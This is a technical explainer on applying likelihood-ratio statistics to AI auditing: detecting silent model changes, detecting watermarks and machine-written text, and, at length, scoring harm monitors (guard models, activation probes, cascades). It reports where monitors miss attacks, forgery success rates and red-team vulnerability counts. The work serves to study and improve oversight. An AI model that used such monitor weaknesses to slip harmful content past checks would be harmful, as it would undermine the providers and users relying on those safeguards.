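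The check measures the total variation distance between the old and new answer frequencies, averaged over the five prompts, rather than computing an LLR. In an idealised case this is equivalent to a ratio test. Suppose the two tied tokens each appear half the time, and after any change the model always outputs the same one, with either equally likely. Three identical answers are then certain under $H_1$ and have probability 1/4 under $H_0$, so the ratio is 4. A mixed result has a ratio of 0. One prompt would give a false alarm 25% of the time, but requiring identical answers on all five prompts gives a ratio of 1,024 and a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The average distance also works when a real change leaves some of the ties intact.

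The method detected small deliberate changes to nine open models with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. Hourly checks would cost \$2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method that uses only output tokens reached an area of 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at \$67 a year. The method also detected a single step of fine-tuning, with an area of 0.87.

Border inputs were also found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched the provider's public changelog, which listed the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one, and two more may have been related to another announced replacement. The others are unconfirmed, so we don't know the false positive rate in live use. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change was in the model itself, its hidden instructions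 or just the hardware.

### Watermarks and an exactly known null hypothesis

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text using a secret key. In the Gumbel-max scheme, at each position, the key generates a random-looking number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every token $w$. The model picks the token with the highest $\log(U_w)/p_w$, where $p_w$ is the token's probability. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with its usual probability.

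The detector uses the key to look up $R$, the number that belonged to the token in the text. If the author didn't use the key, $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 whoever the author was. In watermarked text, the density of $R$ is

$$f(r)=\sum_w r^{1/p_w-1}.$$

So $H_0$ is known exactly, while $H_1$ depends on the model's probabilities, which the detector normally can't see. If two tokens are equally likely, $f(r)=2r$ and the position gives 0.19 nats on average, so collecting 10 nats takes about 50 tokens. If one token has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the average is only 0.03 nats, and collecting 10 takes about 320 tokens. If the model is certain of its next token, the position gives 0 nats.

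*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) compares several ways of filling in the missing alternative distribution. The simplest is to assume the same token probabilities at every position. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the top token has a probability of 90%. If the other 999 share the rest equally, $R=0.9$ has an LLR of −0.01 and $R=0.9999$ has an LLR of 5.9. If a single token has the remaining 10%, the two LLRs are 0.32 and 0.69. The LLR therefore depends heavily on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

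Earlier work by Li and colleagues instead used the least favourable alternative. If the top token's probability never exceeds 90%, that alternative puts 90% on the top token and the remaining 10% on one other token. The operator still has to choose the limit. Ma avoids this choice by averaging over the top token's probability, the number of other tokens that share the remainder, and how unevenly they share it.

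The next table gives miss rates on simulated texts of 100 tokens, with a false positive rate of 5%. The last column shows the largest gap between each rule's miss rate and that of the best rule tested, across a wider set of simulations with up to 700 tokens.

| Rule | Missed if 1 other token is possible | Missed if 64 others are | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable, top token at most 90% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 7.9 |
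| Least favourable, top token at most 99.5% | 68.0% | 3.1% | 54.9 |
| Average over the top token's probability only | 19.5% | 3.9% | 9.6 |
| Average over the other tokens too | 14.0% | 2.6% | 0.8 |
| Simple score, $-\log(1-R)$ | 13.7% | 4.9% | 2.9 |

Like any mixture ratio, Ma's full average is guaranteed to be best only on average for the chosen weights, but in these simulations it always performed close to the best rule tested.

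The full average did less well on real text. Ma generated watermarked and ordinary text from two language models at matching temperatures. On prompts not used to design the method, the full average had an area under the ROC curve 0.01 to 0.06 higher than the average over the top token alone. But the simple score, which requires no assumptions about the model's probabilities, beat the full average in all eight comparisons, by up to 0.011. The chosen weights evidently didn't match real text closely enough for their optimality to matter.

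Ma also found a flaw in an existing benchmark, where the watermarked text was generated at a temperature of 0.1 and the ordinary text at a temperature of 1. Low-temperature text is repetitive, so counting the distinct values of $R$ separated the two with an area of at least 0.997. A detector could therefore do well by detecting repetition instead of the watermark.

The limit on false alarms is more robust than the optimality. The running product of Ma's ratios is an e-process, so a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however badly the weights fit. The limit can fail if the assumptions of the null hypothesis are wrong, for example if a repeated phrase makes the detector reuse the same random numbers. Ma does not guarantee this limit for the tests on real text.

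### When a count is the ratio test

For some watermarks, the detector doesn't need to know how strong the pattern is. Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) designed one in *TANGO* for language models that fill in a text's positions in no fixed order. A key divides the vocabulary into three colours. At most positions, the model favours the colour that fits the token two places away, according to a secret rule. The detector checks all $T$ such pairs in the finished text and counts the number $C$ that fit.

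In ordinary text, a pair should fit by chance with probability 1/3. Suppose the watermark raises this to $\mu$ for every pair, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{LLR}=C\log(3\mu)+(T-C)\log\frac{3(1-\mu)}{2}.$$

For any $\mu$ above 1/3, the log-likelihood ratio increases with $C$. If $\mu$ is 0.6, a fitting pair adds 0.59 nats and any other pair subtracts 0.51. If $\mu$ is 0.45, the amounts are 0.30 and 0.19, but texts of the same length rank in the same order. Flagging texts with high counts is therefore the best test whatever the watermark's strength, as for any family with a monotone likelihood ratio.

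Arabi and colleagues prove a version of this result under three approximations, including that the pairs are independent. In reality, the watermark has little effect where the model is confident, so a detector with access to the model's probabilities would give those pairs less weight than a plain count does.

The null hypothesis is also less exact than in the Gumbel scheme, because natural text doesn't use the three colours equally. With the default key, the colours cover 32%, 29% and 39% of tokens. An alternative colour assignment that grouped words of similar meaning produced false positives on 30.5% of ordinary texts. Arabi and colleagues therefore set the threshold by testing each model's unwatermarked text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected 97% of watermarked texts from one model and 100% from another. Deleting 30% of the words reduced the 97% to 68%, because each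 deletion breaks every pair that spans it.

A high count is evidence that a text carries the watermark, but not necessarily that the provider's model wrote it, because the watermark can be forged. In one test, attackers studied 200 watermarked texts and tried to imitate the pattern. TANGO's detector passed 4% of their forgeries, compared with 51% for a simpler watermark that always favours the same words. When the attackers pushed their own model twice as hard towards the pattern, the rates rose to 55% for TANGO and 98% for the simpler watermark.

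### Machine-written text without a watermark

If there is no watermark, both distributions are unknown. $H_0$ covers everything that people write, and $H_1$ covers the output of whichever model the author may have used. A detector can still flag text to which some language model assigns high probability, but this relies on a guess at $p_1$ and ignores $p_0$. One such detector, a baseline in *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026), caught 73% of texts by GPT-3.5 but only 5.5% of texts by Claude Instant at a false positive rate of 1%.

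Their own method represents the text as a vector $z$, whose distribution is easier to model than that of the text itself. An "observer" language model reads the text, and the method adds a fixed *steering vector* to the model's activations at an intermediate layer. It then averages the activations over the last few layers and the later tokens, and scales the result to length one to get $z$. The method learns the steering vector from labelled examples, choosing the one that best separates human from machine text, and leaves the observer's own parameters unchanged.

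Liang and Li assume that $z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\mu\cdot z}$, where $\mu$ is the average direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it. If human and machine texts have directions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same $\kappa$, the normalising constants cancel and

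$$\text{LLR}=\kappa(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot z.$$

The best test then projects $z$ onto one fixed direction and flags high values. With different values of $\kappa$, the LLR would still be linear in $z$, but with direction $\kappa_1\mu_1-\kappa_0\mu_0$ and an added constant.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies here only to $z$, which may not keep all the evidence in the text, and only if the assumed distributions are right. Liang and Li choose the threshold from a separate sample of human texts, so control of false positives doesn't depend on those distributions. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false positive rate differs from the target by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}+1/n$ for a sample of $n$ texts. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, this bound is 4.4 percentage points, so with a target of 1% the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. Reducing the bound to half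 a point would take about 74,000 human texts. The actual difference will usually be smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, but the bound assumes that future human texts resemble the sample.

After training on 512 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 texts, the detector caught all the new GPT-3.5 texts and 83% of the Claude Instant texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Both models date from around 2023, so the results may not carry over to current ones. In a separate test, paraphrasing reduced recall from 97% to 24% when a language model polished the text, and to 67% when the text was translated into another language and back.

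The choice of observer mattered just as much. At the same false positive rate, recall was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B but 31% with Mistral-7B and 19% with Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size. Liang and Li found that neither size nor recency explained the differences. The lemma identifies the best rule for a given set of observations, so it can't be used to choose the observer.

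## Monitors for harmful requests and outputs

A provider that wants to catch requests for help with a weapon can't compute the probability of a message under each hypothesis, as an auditor can when both hypotheses are language models. Providers therefore train harm monitors on labelled examples. Most monitors are either *guard models*, which are language models that classify text, or *activation probes*, which are small classifiers that take the internal activations of the protected model as input. Both kinds give each message a score, and the question is how far that score can be treated as a log-likelihood ratio (LLR).

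### What a guard model's score measures

Most guard models read a conversation and predict one more token, a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A natural score is $\log P(\text{unsafe})-\log P(\text{safe})$. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses this score for Meta's Llama Guard 3. If developers train the verdict with cross-entropy, subtracting the training set's prior log odds turns the score into an LLR, provided the guard has learned the right probabilities and real traffic resembles the training data.

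An operator can partly check this without any harmful examples. By the $1/k$ bound on misleading ratios, at most 1% of benign messages can have an LLR above 4.6. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a guard model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The model gave 1% of benign prompts a probability of harm within $10^{-8}$ of 1, which corresponds to log odds of at least 18.4. For these to be correct posterior log odds, the prior odds would have to be at least a million to one in favour of harm. Rounding errors decided some of the verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next. Such a score can still rank messages, but adding it to other evidence or comparing it with a threshold calculated from the losses for each kind of error would be a mistake.

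*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model that estimates the ratio explicitly. It is based on LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The guard hides some of the tokens in the message, adds the label "unsafe" to the context, and computes the log-probability of the hidden tokens. It averages this over several random choices of tokens, does the same with the label "safe", and uses the difference between the two averages as its score.

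When the guard judges a model's reply, the prompt stays visible. The score then estimates

$$\log\frac{p_1(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}{p_0(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})},$$

which is the evidence that the reply adds to whatever the prompt already provided. The LLR of the whole exchange is this plus the LLR of the prompt.

The method estimates only a lower bound on each log-likelihood, so the difference between two estimates can be too high or too low. But Lek and colleagues also trained the difference directly, as the logit in a cross-entropy loss on 40,000 examples. Because half of the examples were unsafe, the ideal logit is the LLR. The guard had the best average F1 score on held-out benchmarks among the guards they compared. Its expected calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, but an average gap of almost nine percentage points between predicted probabilities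 and observed frequencies is still large when harmful messages are rare.

### Why a probe can be linear

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers at each layer. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of these activations. One justification is that the weighted sum is the exact LLR if the activations $a$ follow a multivariate normal distribution in each class, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Apart from a shared constant, the log density in class $i$ is then

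$$-\tfrac12(a-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_i)=-\tfrac12a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a+\mu_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}a-\tfrac12\mu_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_i.$$

The quadratic term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the difference:

$$\text{LLR}(a)=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}a-\tfrac12\big(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1-\mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\big).$$

Let $d^2=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. The LLR is normally distributed with variance $d^2$ and mean $d^2/2$ for harmful messages and $-d^2/2$ for benign ones. The ROC curve depends only on $d$, regardless of the number of activations. Our running example of $N(0,1)$ against $N(2,1)$ has $d=2$.

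The covariance matters because activations share noise. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Harm raises the mean of the first by 1 and doesn't change the mean of the second. The best weights are 2.78 and −2.22. The second activation contains no evidence on its own, but subtracting it removes some of the noise from the first. This raises $d$ from 1 to 1.67 and recall at a 1% false positive rate from 9% to 25%.

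A linear probe doesn't require normal distributions, because logistic regression learns the LLR whenever the LLR is linear in the activations. If the distributions are normal but their covariance matrices differ, the LLR has quadratic terms, and a linear probe can only approximate it.

Some monitors use class averages without the covariance. Latent Guard takes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the average for harmful prompts, subtracts the similarity to the average for harmless prompts, and averages the difference over layers. At a single layer, this difference is proportional to the LLR between two von Mises–Fisher distributions with the same spread, as in Liang and Li's detector of machine-written text. But averaging over layers treats them as independent, although each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's.

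*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* does use covariances. It compresses the activations into 256 numbers and fits a normal distribution to each benign and each malicious data set. The score is the distance to the nearest benign cluster minus the distance to the nearest malicious one, with distances scaled by each cluster's covariance. The paper says this approximates the LLR. For two clusters with equal covariance, however, the LLR is half the difference of the *squared* distances. The score and the LLR then always have the same sign, but they can rank inputs differently. For example, an input at distances of 3 and 1 from the benign and malicious centres has a score of 2 and an LLR of 4, while one at distances of 10 and 8.5 has a lower score of 1.5 but a higher LLR of 13.9. The unsquared score may be safer for unusual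 inputs, because with equal covariances it can never exceed the distance between the two centres, so it limits extreme evidence much as Huber's clipping does.

### From tokens to a whole prompt

A probe gives each token a score, and the developer must combine these into one score for the prompt. If a harmful passage occupies a small part of a long prompt, averaging dilutes it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long benign prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. In an idealised case, harm appears at just one of $n$ positions, all equally likely, and the tokens are otherwise independent. The LLR of the prompt is then the logarithm of the average of the tokens' likelihood ratios. If one token dominates, this is roughly that token's LLR minus $\log n$. A threshold on the highest score should therefore be 4.6 nats higher for prompts of a million tokens than for prompts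 of 10,000.

The results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) show both errors. The Google DeepMind team trained probes with cross-entropy to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. The last row is for a language model that the team prompted to classify requests.

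| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Benign security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of 20 maxima over tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
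| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probe in the fourth row, which the team selected for further tests, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but was 22 times as expensive to train.

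The third column of figures shows that a classifier's overall false positive rate depends on the mix of benign traffic, which is part of $H_0$. A threshold that flags under 1% of ordinary traffic can flag 7% to 14% of legitimate questions about security.

### One harmful message in 10,000

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 37% at a false positive rate of 1%, as in the running example. Out of a million messages, the monitor flags 37 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 37 of the 10,036 flags, about 0.4%, are correct. Even with perfect recall, only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

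The prior log odds are −9.2, so a message needs an LLR of 9.2 to be as likely harmful as benign. A flag alone gives an LLR of $\log 37=3.6$. The message's score can give a higher LLR, but in the running example only about one harmful message in 6,400 reaches 9.2. For half of all flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of 0.0037%, or one benign message in 27,000. Karne's pool of 10,000 benign prompts is large enough to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but it would be too small to measure a rate of 0.0037%.

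Whether a low share of correct flags is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This corresponds to a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10, or an LLR of 2.3. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this weighting would make one miss count as much as 1,000 false alarms. That could be reasonable if a flag triggers a further check, but not if it suspends a customer's account.

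The area under the ROC curve reveals little here, because false positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. Consider three monitors with an area of 0.92:

- One gives 84% of harmful messages a score that no benign message ever gets, and ranks the rest at random. At a 1% false positive rate its recall is 84%.
- The monitor in the running example has a recall of 37%.
- One gives the same high score to every harmful message and to 16% of benign ones. An operator who can flag only 1% of benign messages must choose among these at random, for a recall of 6%.

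Only with the first of these could the operator set a threshold at which every flag is correct.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. Their attention probe had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, however, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. They concluded that neither could be used alone where false positives affect users directly. Real traffic would probably be harder, because they labelled the test conversations with another language model and discarded the ambiguous ones.

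Running the probes takes about a millionth of the compute needed to run the language models, because the protected model has already computed the activations. An operator could therefore run a probe on everything and combine its score with other evidence.

### When monitors' evidence adds up

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the scores that two monitors give the same message. By the definition of conditional probability,

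$$\log\frac{p_1(s_1,s_2)}{p_0(s_1,s_2)}=\log\frac{p_1(s_1)}{p_0(s_1)}+\log\frac{p_1(s_2\mid s_1)}{p_0(s_2\mid s_1)}.$$

The second term on the right is the evidence that $s_2$ adds once we know $s_1$. If the scores are independent under each hypothesis, this term is the LLR of $s_2$, and the two LLRs add. Otherwise, we need their joint distribution to compute it.

Suppose both monitors are as good as the one in the running example, and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ among harmful messages and also among benign ones. Applying the formula for normal distributions gives

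$$\text{LLR}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{\text{LLR}(s_1)+\text{LLR}(s_2)}{1+\rho}.$$

| Correlation within each class | Joint LLR | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the sum | 69% |
| 0.5 | the sum divided by 1.5 | 49% |
| 0.8 | the sum divided by 1.8 | 41% |
| 1 | the sum divided by 2 | 37% |

Adding the LLRs still ranks messages correctly here, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order. But the sum exaggerates the evidence, and the second monitor helps much less when the two make similar errors.

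If one monitor is weaker, simple ways of combining the two can perform worse than the stronger monitor alone. Suppose the second monitor's scores on harmful examples have a mean of 1 instead of 2, with a correlation of 0.5 between the monitors. The joint LLR then equals the first monitor's LLR, so the best weight for the second is zero. The first monitor alone has a recall of 37%. Adding the two LLRs lowers this to 33%, and averaging the raw scores lowers it to 28%. With enough labelled examples, a logistic regression on both scores would give the second a weight close to zero.

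Karne's test, published in September 2026, compared seven monitors: four guard models, two activation probes and a version of Latent Guard. It set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of benign prompts, then counted misses among 344 harmful requests that the protected model sometimes answers. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. Karne also combined monitors by ranking each request's score among the benign scores from the same monitor, then averaging the ranks across monitors. Of the 21 possible pairs, only gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard, another guard model, beat the best single monitor, missing 133.

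When pairs of monitors flagged a request if either monitor flagged it, no pair beat the best single monitor with the same limit of 1% of benign prompts flagged. Combining all seven monitors this way missed 184 harmful requests. When each monitor in a pair kept its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed only 108, but it flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

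These results look less discouraging if one compares each pair with its own members. Four of the monitors were of similar quality, missing between 245 and 270 requests. Averaging ranks did better than either member alone in all six pairs among these four and in the pair of the two best monitors, but in none of the other 14 pairs. The worst monitor, Llama Guard 3, missed 321 requests and made every partner worse. This fits the calculation above, in which averaging helps equally good monitors and can hurt unequal ones. Ranks are also poor substitutes for LLRs, because the 99th and 99.99th percentiles differ by less than 0.01 in rank, even if the evidence at the higher one is much stronger. Neither of Karne's rules estimates the joint ratio, so a learned combination might do better.

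McKenzie and colleagues instead average two monitors' probabilities, which can also misrank messages. A message with probabilities of 99% and 50% has a lower average than one with 90% from both monitors. But if the monitors are independent and their training data was balanced, the first message has a slightly higher sum of LLRs (4.6 against 4.4).

### Running the cheap monitor first

An operator can avoid running every monitor on every message by using a *cascade*, in which a monitor that needs little compute scores all messages and sends some of them to one that needs more. If the first monitor uses $c_1$ units of compute per message, the second uses $c_2$, and the first sends on a fraction $e$ of messages, the average compute per message is $c_1+e\,c_2$.

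*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both terms. To block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company started with a guard model that reads each reply together with its prompt. It then added a smaller guard in front, which cost about a third as much to run and sent about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. By the formula, the average cost is $1/3+0.1=0.43$ times that of the larger guard alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so escalating less would have saved little.

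Replacing the smaller guard with a linear probe almost eliminates $c_1$. The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small language model needs about 8 billion. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the system's compute fell to about 0.055 times that of the larger guard, roughly an eighth of the previous cascade's. With a more efficient second stage as well, the system used about a fortieth of the compute of the original single guard.

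A harmful message that the first stage misses never reaches the second, but this may reduce recall only slightly if the final threshold is high. For example, if an operator has two independent monitors like the one in the running example and can flag only 0.01% of benign messages, running both monitors on every message and adding the LLRs catches about 19% of harmful messages. Running the second monitor only on the 5.5% of messages with the highest first scores catches about 18%, because a message with a low first score would need an extremely high second score to reach the threshold.

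For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's system combines the two logits as

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}.$$

With nearly equal weights, this ranks exchanges almost as adding the logits would. In separate tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a guard had less correlated scores on attempted attacks than two guards did, and that combining a probe with a guard worked better than combining two guards. They chose the weights for these combinations using the test data, so the measured advantage may be somewhat too large.

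The probe's logit isn't meant to be an LLR. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, those words don't favor either class, so ordinary cross-entropy with balanced classes would train the probe to output a logit of zero there. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to output a confident "harmless" until the harmful content appeared. They gave more weight in the loss to the tokens with the highest logits, so that low logits early in a harmful exchange would add almost nothing to the loss. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd token from triggering a refusal. Both changes reduced the success rate of attacks in their tests.

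The team ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of these refusals would be correct.

The cascade also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities found by paid testers, with one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single guard and 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation of classifiers. These counts are too small to establish an improvement over the single guard, so the evidence that the cascade is more robust is much weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the single guard's observed rate, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At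 the previous generation's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time.

Google's cascade clears a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. This resembles Wald's sequential test, with the language model as the second observation. Kramár and colleagues report that using Gemini 2.5 Flash for 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. However, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the team swept the thresholds on the test data.

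McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. This works on their test data because half of the conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the median message is an ordinary benign one, and the operator would waste compute rechecking messages that were never in doubt. The second stage should recheck the messages whose first score leaves the final decision uncertain.

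### Calibration when traffic changes

Recent measurements suggest that guard models are poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right, then tested them on 13 data sets not used in training. The best model had an expected calibration error of 0.206, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards' scores change when the same content is reworded, especially in smaller models. Training the guards to be consistent also improved their calibration.

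A low calibration error isn't enough either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) endorses an earlier argument that the average error doesn't limit the risk, because it ignores where in the range of scores the errors occur. Suppose the monitor whose flags are correct 0.4% of the time assigns a 90% probability of harm to every message it flags and accurate probabilities to the rest. The probabilities for flagged messages are almost 90 percentage points too high, but these messages are only 1% of traffic. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.009, about a tenth of the error for the guard by Lek and colleagues.

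The false positive rate also changes with traffic. Karne set thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On benign prompts from a similar collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. If recall stays at 37%, a flag's likelihood ratio falls from 37 to between 10 and 18. Recalibrating on recent benign traffic can restore the 1% rate, but the stricter threshold will lower recall. *Confidently Wrong* also cites studies in which deployed filters missed a growing share of attacks over months as the attacks changed, a trend that can't be detected from benign traffic.

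A test can hide these problems if its benign examples come from the same source as the training data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* shows this with a simple detector trained only on 414 benign examples. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.994 when the benign test examples came from the same collection. Every test example from elsewhere was an attack, so the detector could have scored this well by recognising the collection.

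Karne also found that every monitor had lower recall on the harmful requests that the protected model answered than on those it refused, so overall recall overstates the share of harmful answers a monitor would prevent. A monitor is useful for the evidence it adds to the model's own refusal. This added evidence is the second term in the rule for combining scores.

Mishra and colleagues (October 2026) treat refusal as a detector. They tested 38 activation-based monitors on 15 language models, using harmful and harmless prompts whose style differed from the training data. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table shows medians over the models. "End of request" means the monitor reads the activations at the request's last token,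 and "just before the reply" means it reads them at the last token before the model starts to answer.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 32% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings, without access to the model | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

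On prompts like those in training, the activation monitors had areas of at least 0.998. On the new prompts, the published version of Latent Guard fell to 0.62 at the end of the request, and the linear probe fell to 0.81. The probe did about as well as a classifier trained on the same examples but given only the text, so the activations seem to have added little.

The version of Latent Guard that reads activations just before the reply did best, but its score mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. It flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that the model answered. An operator who added this monitor's LLR to the LLR of a refusal would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. Some of the prompts counted as answered weren't really answered, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. They checked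 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help.

The false alarm rate of 4.5% is also much higher than most operators could accept, and the ranking of the monitors might differ at 0.1%. The ranking also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only harmless requests that contained alarming words, linear probes with enough training examples caught far more harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold, the probe that reads the end of the request also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them.
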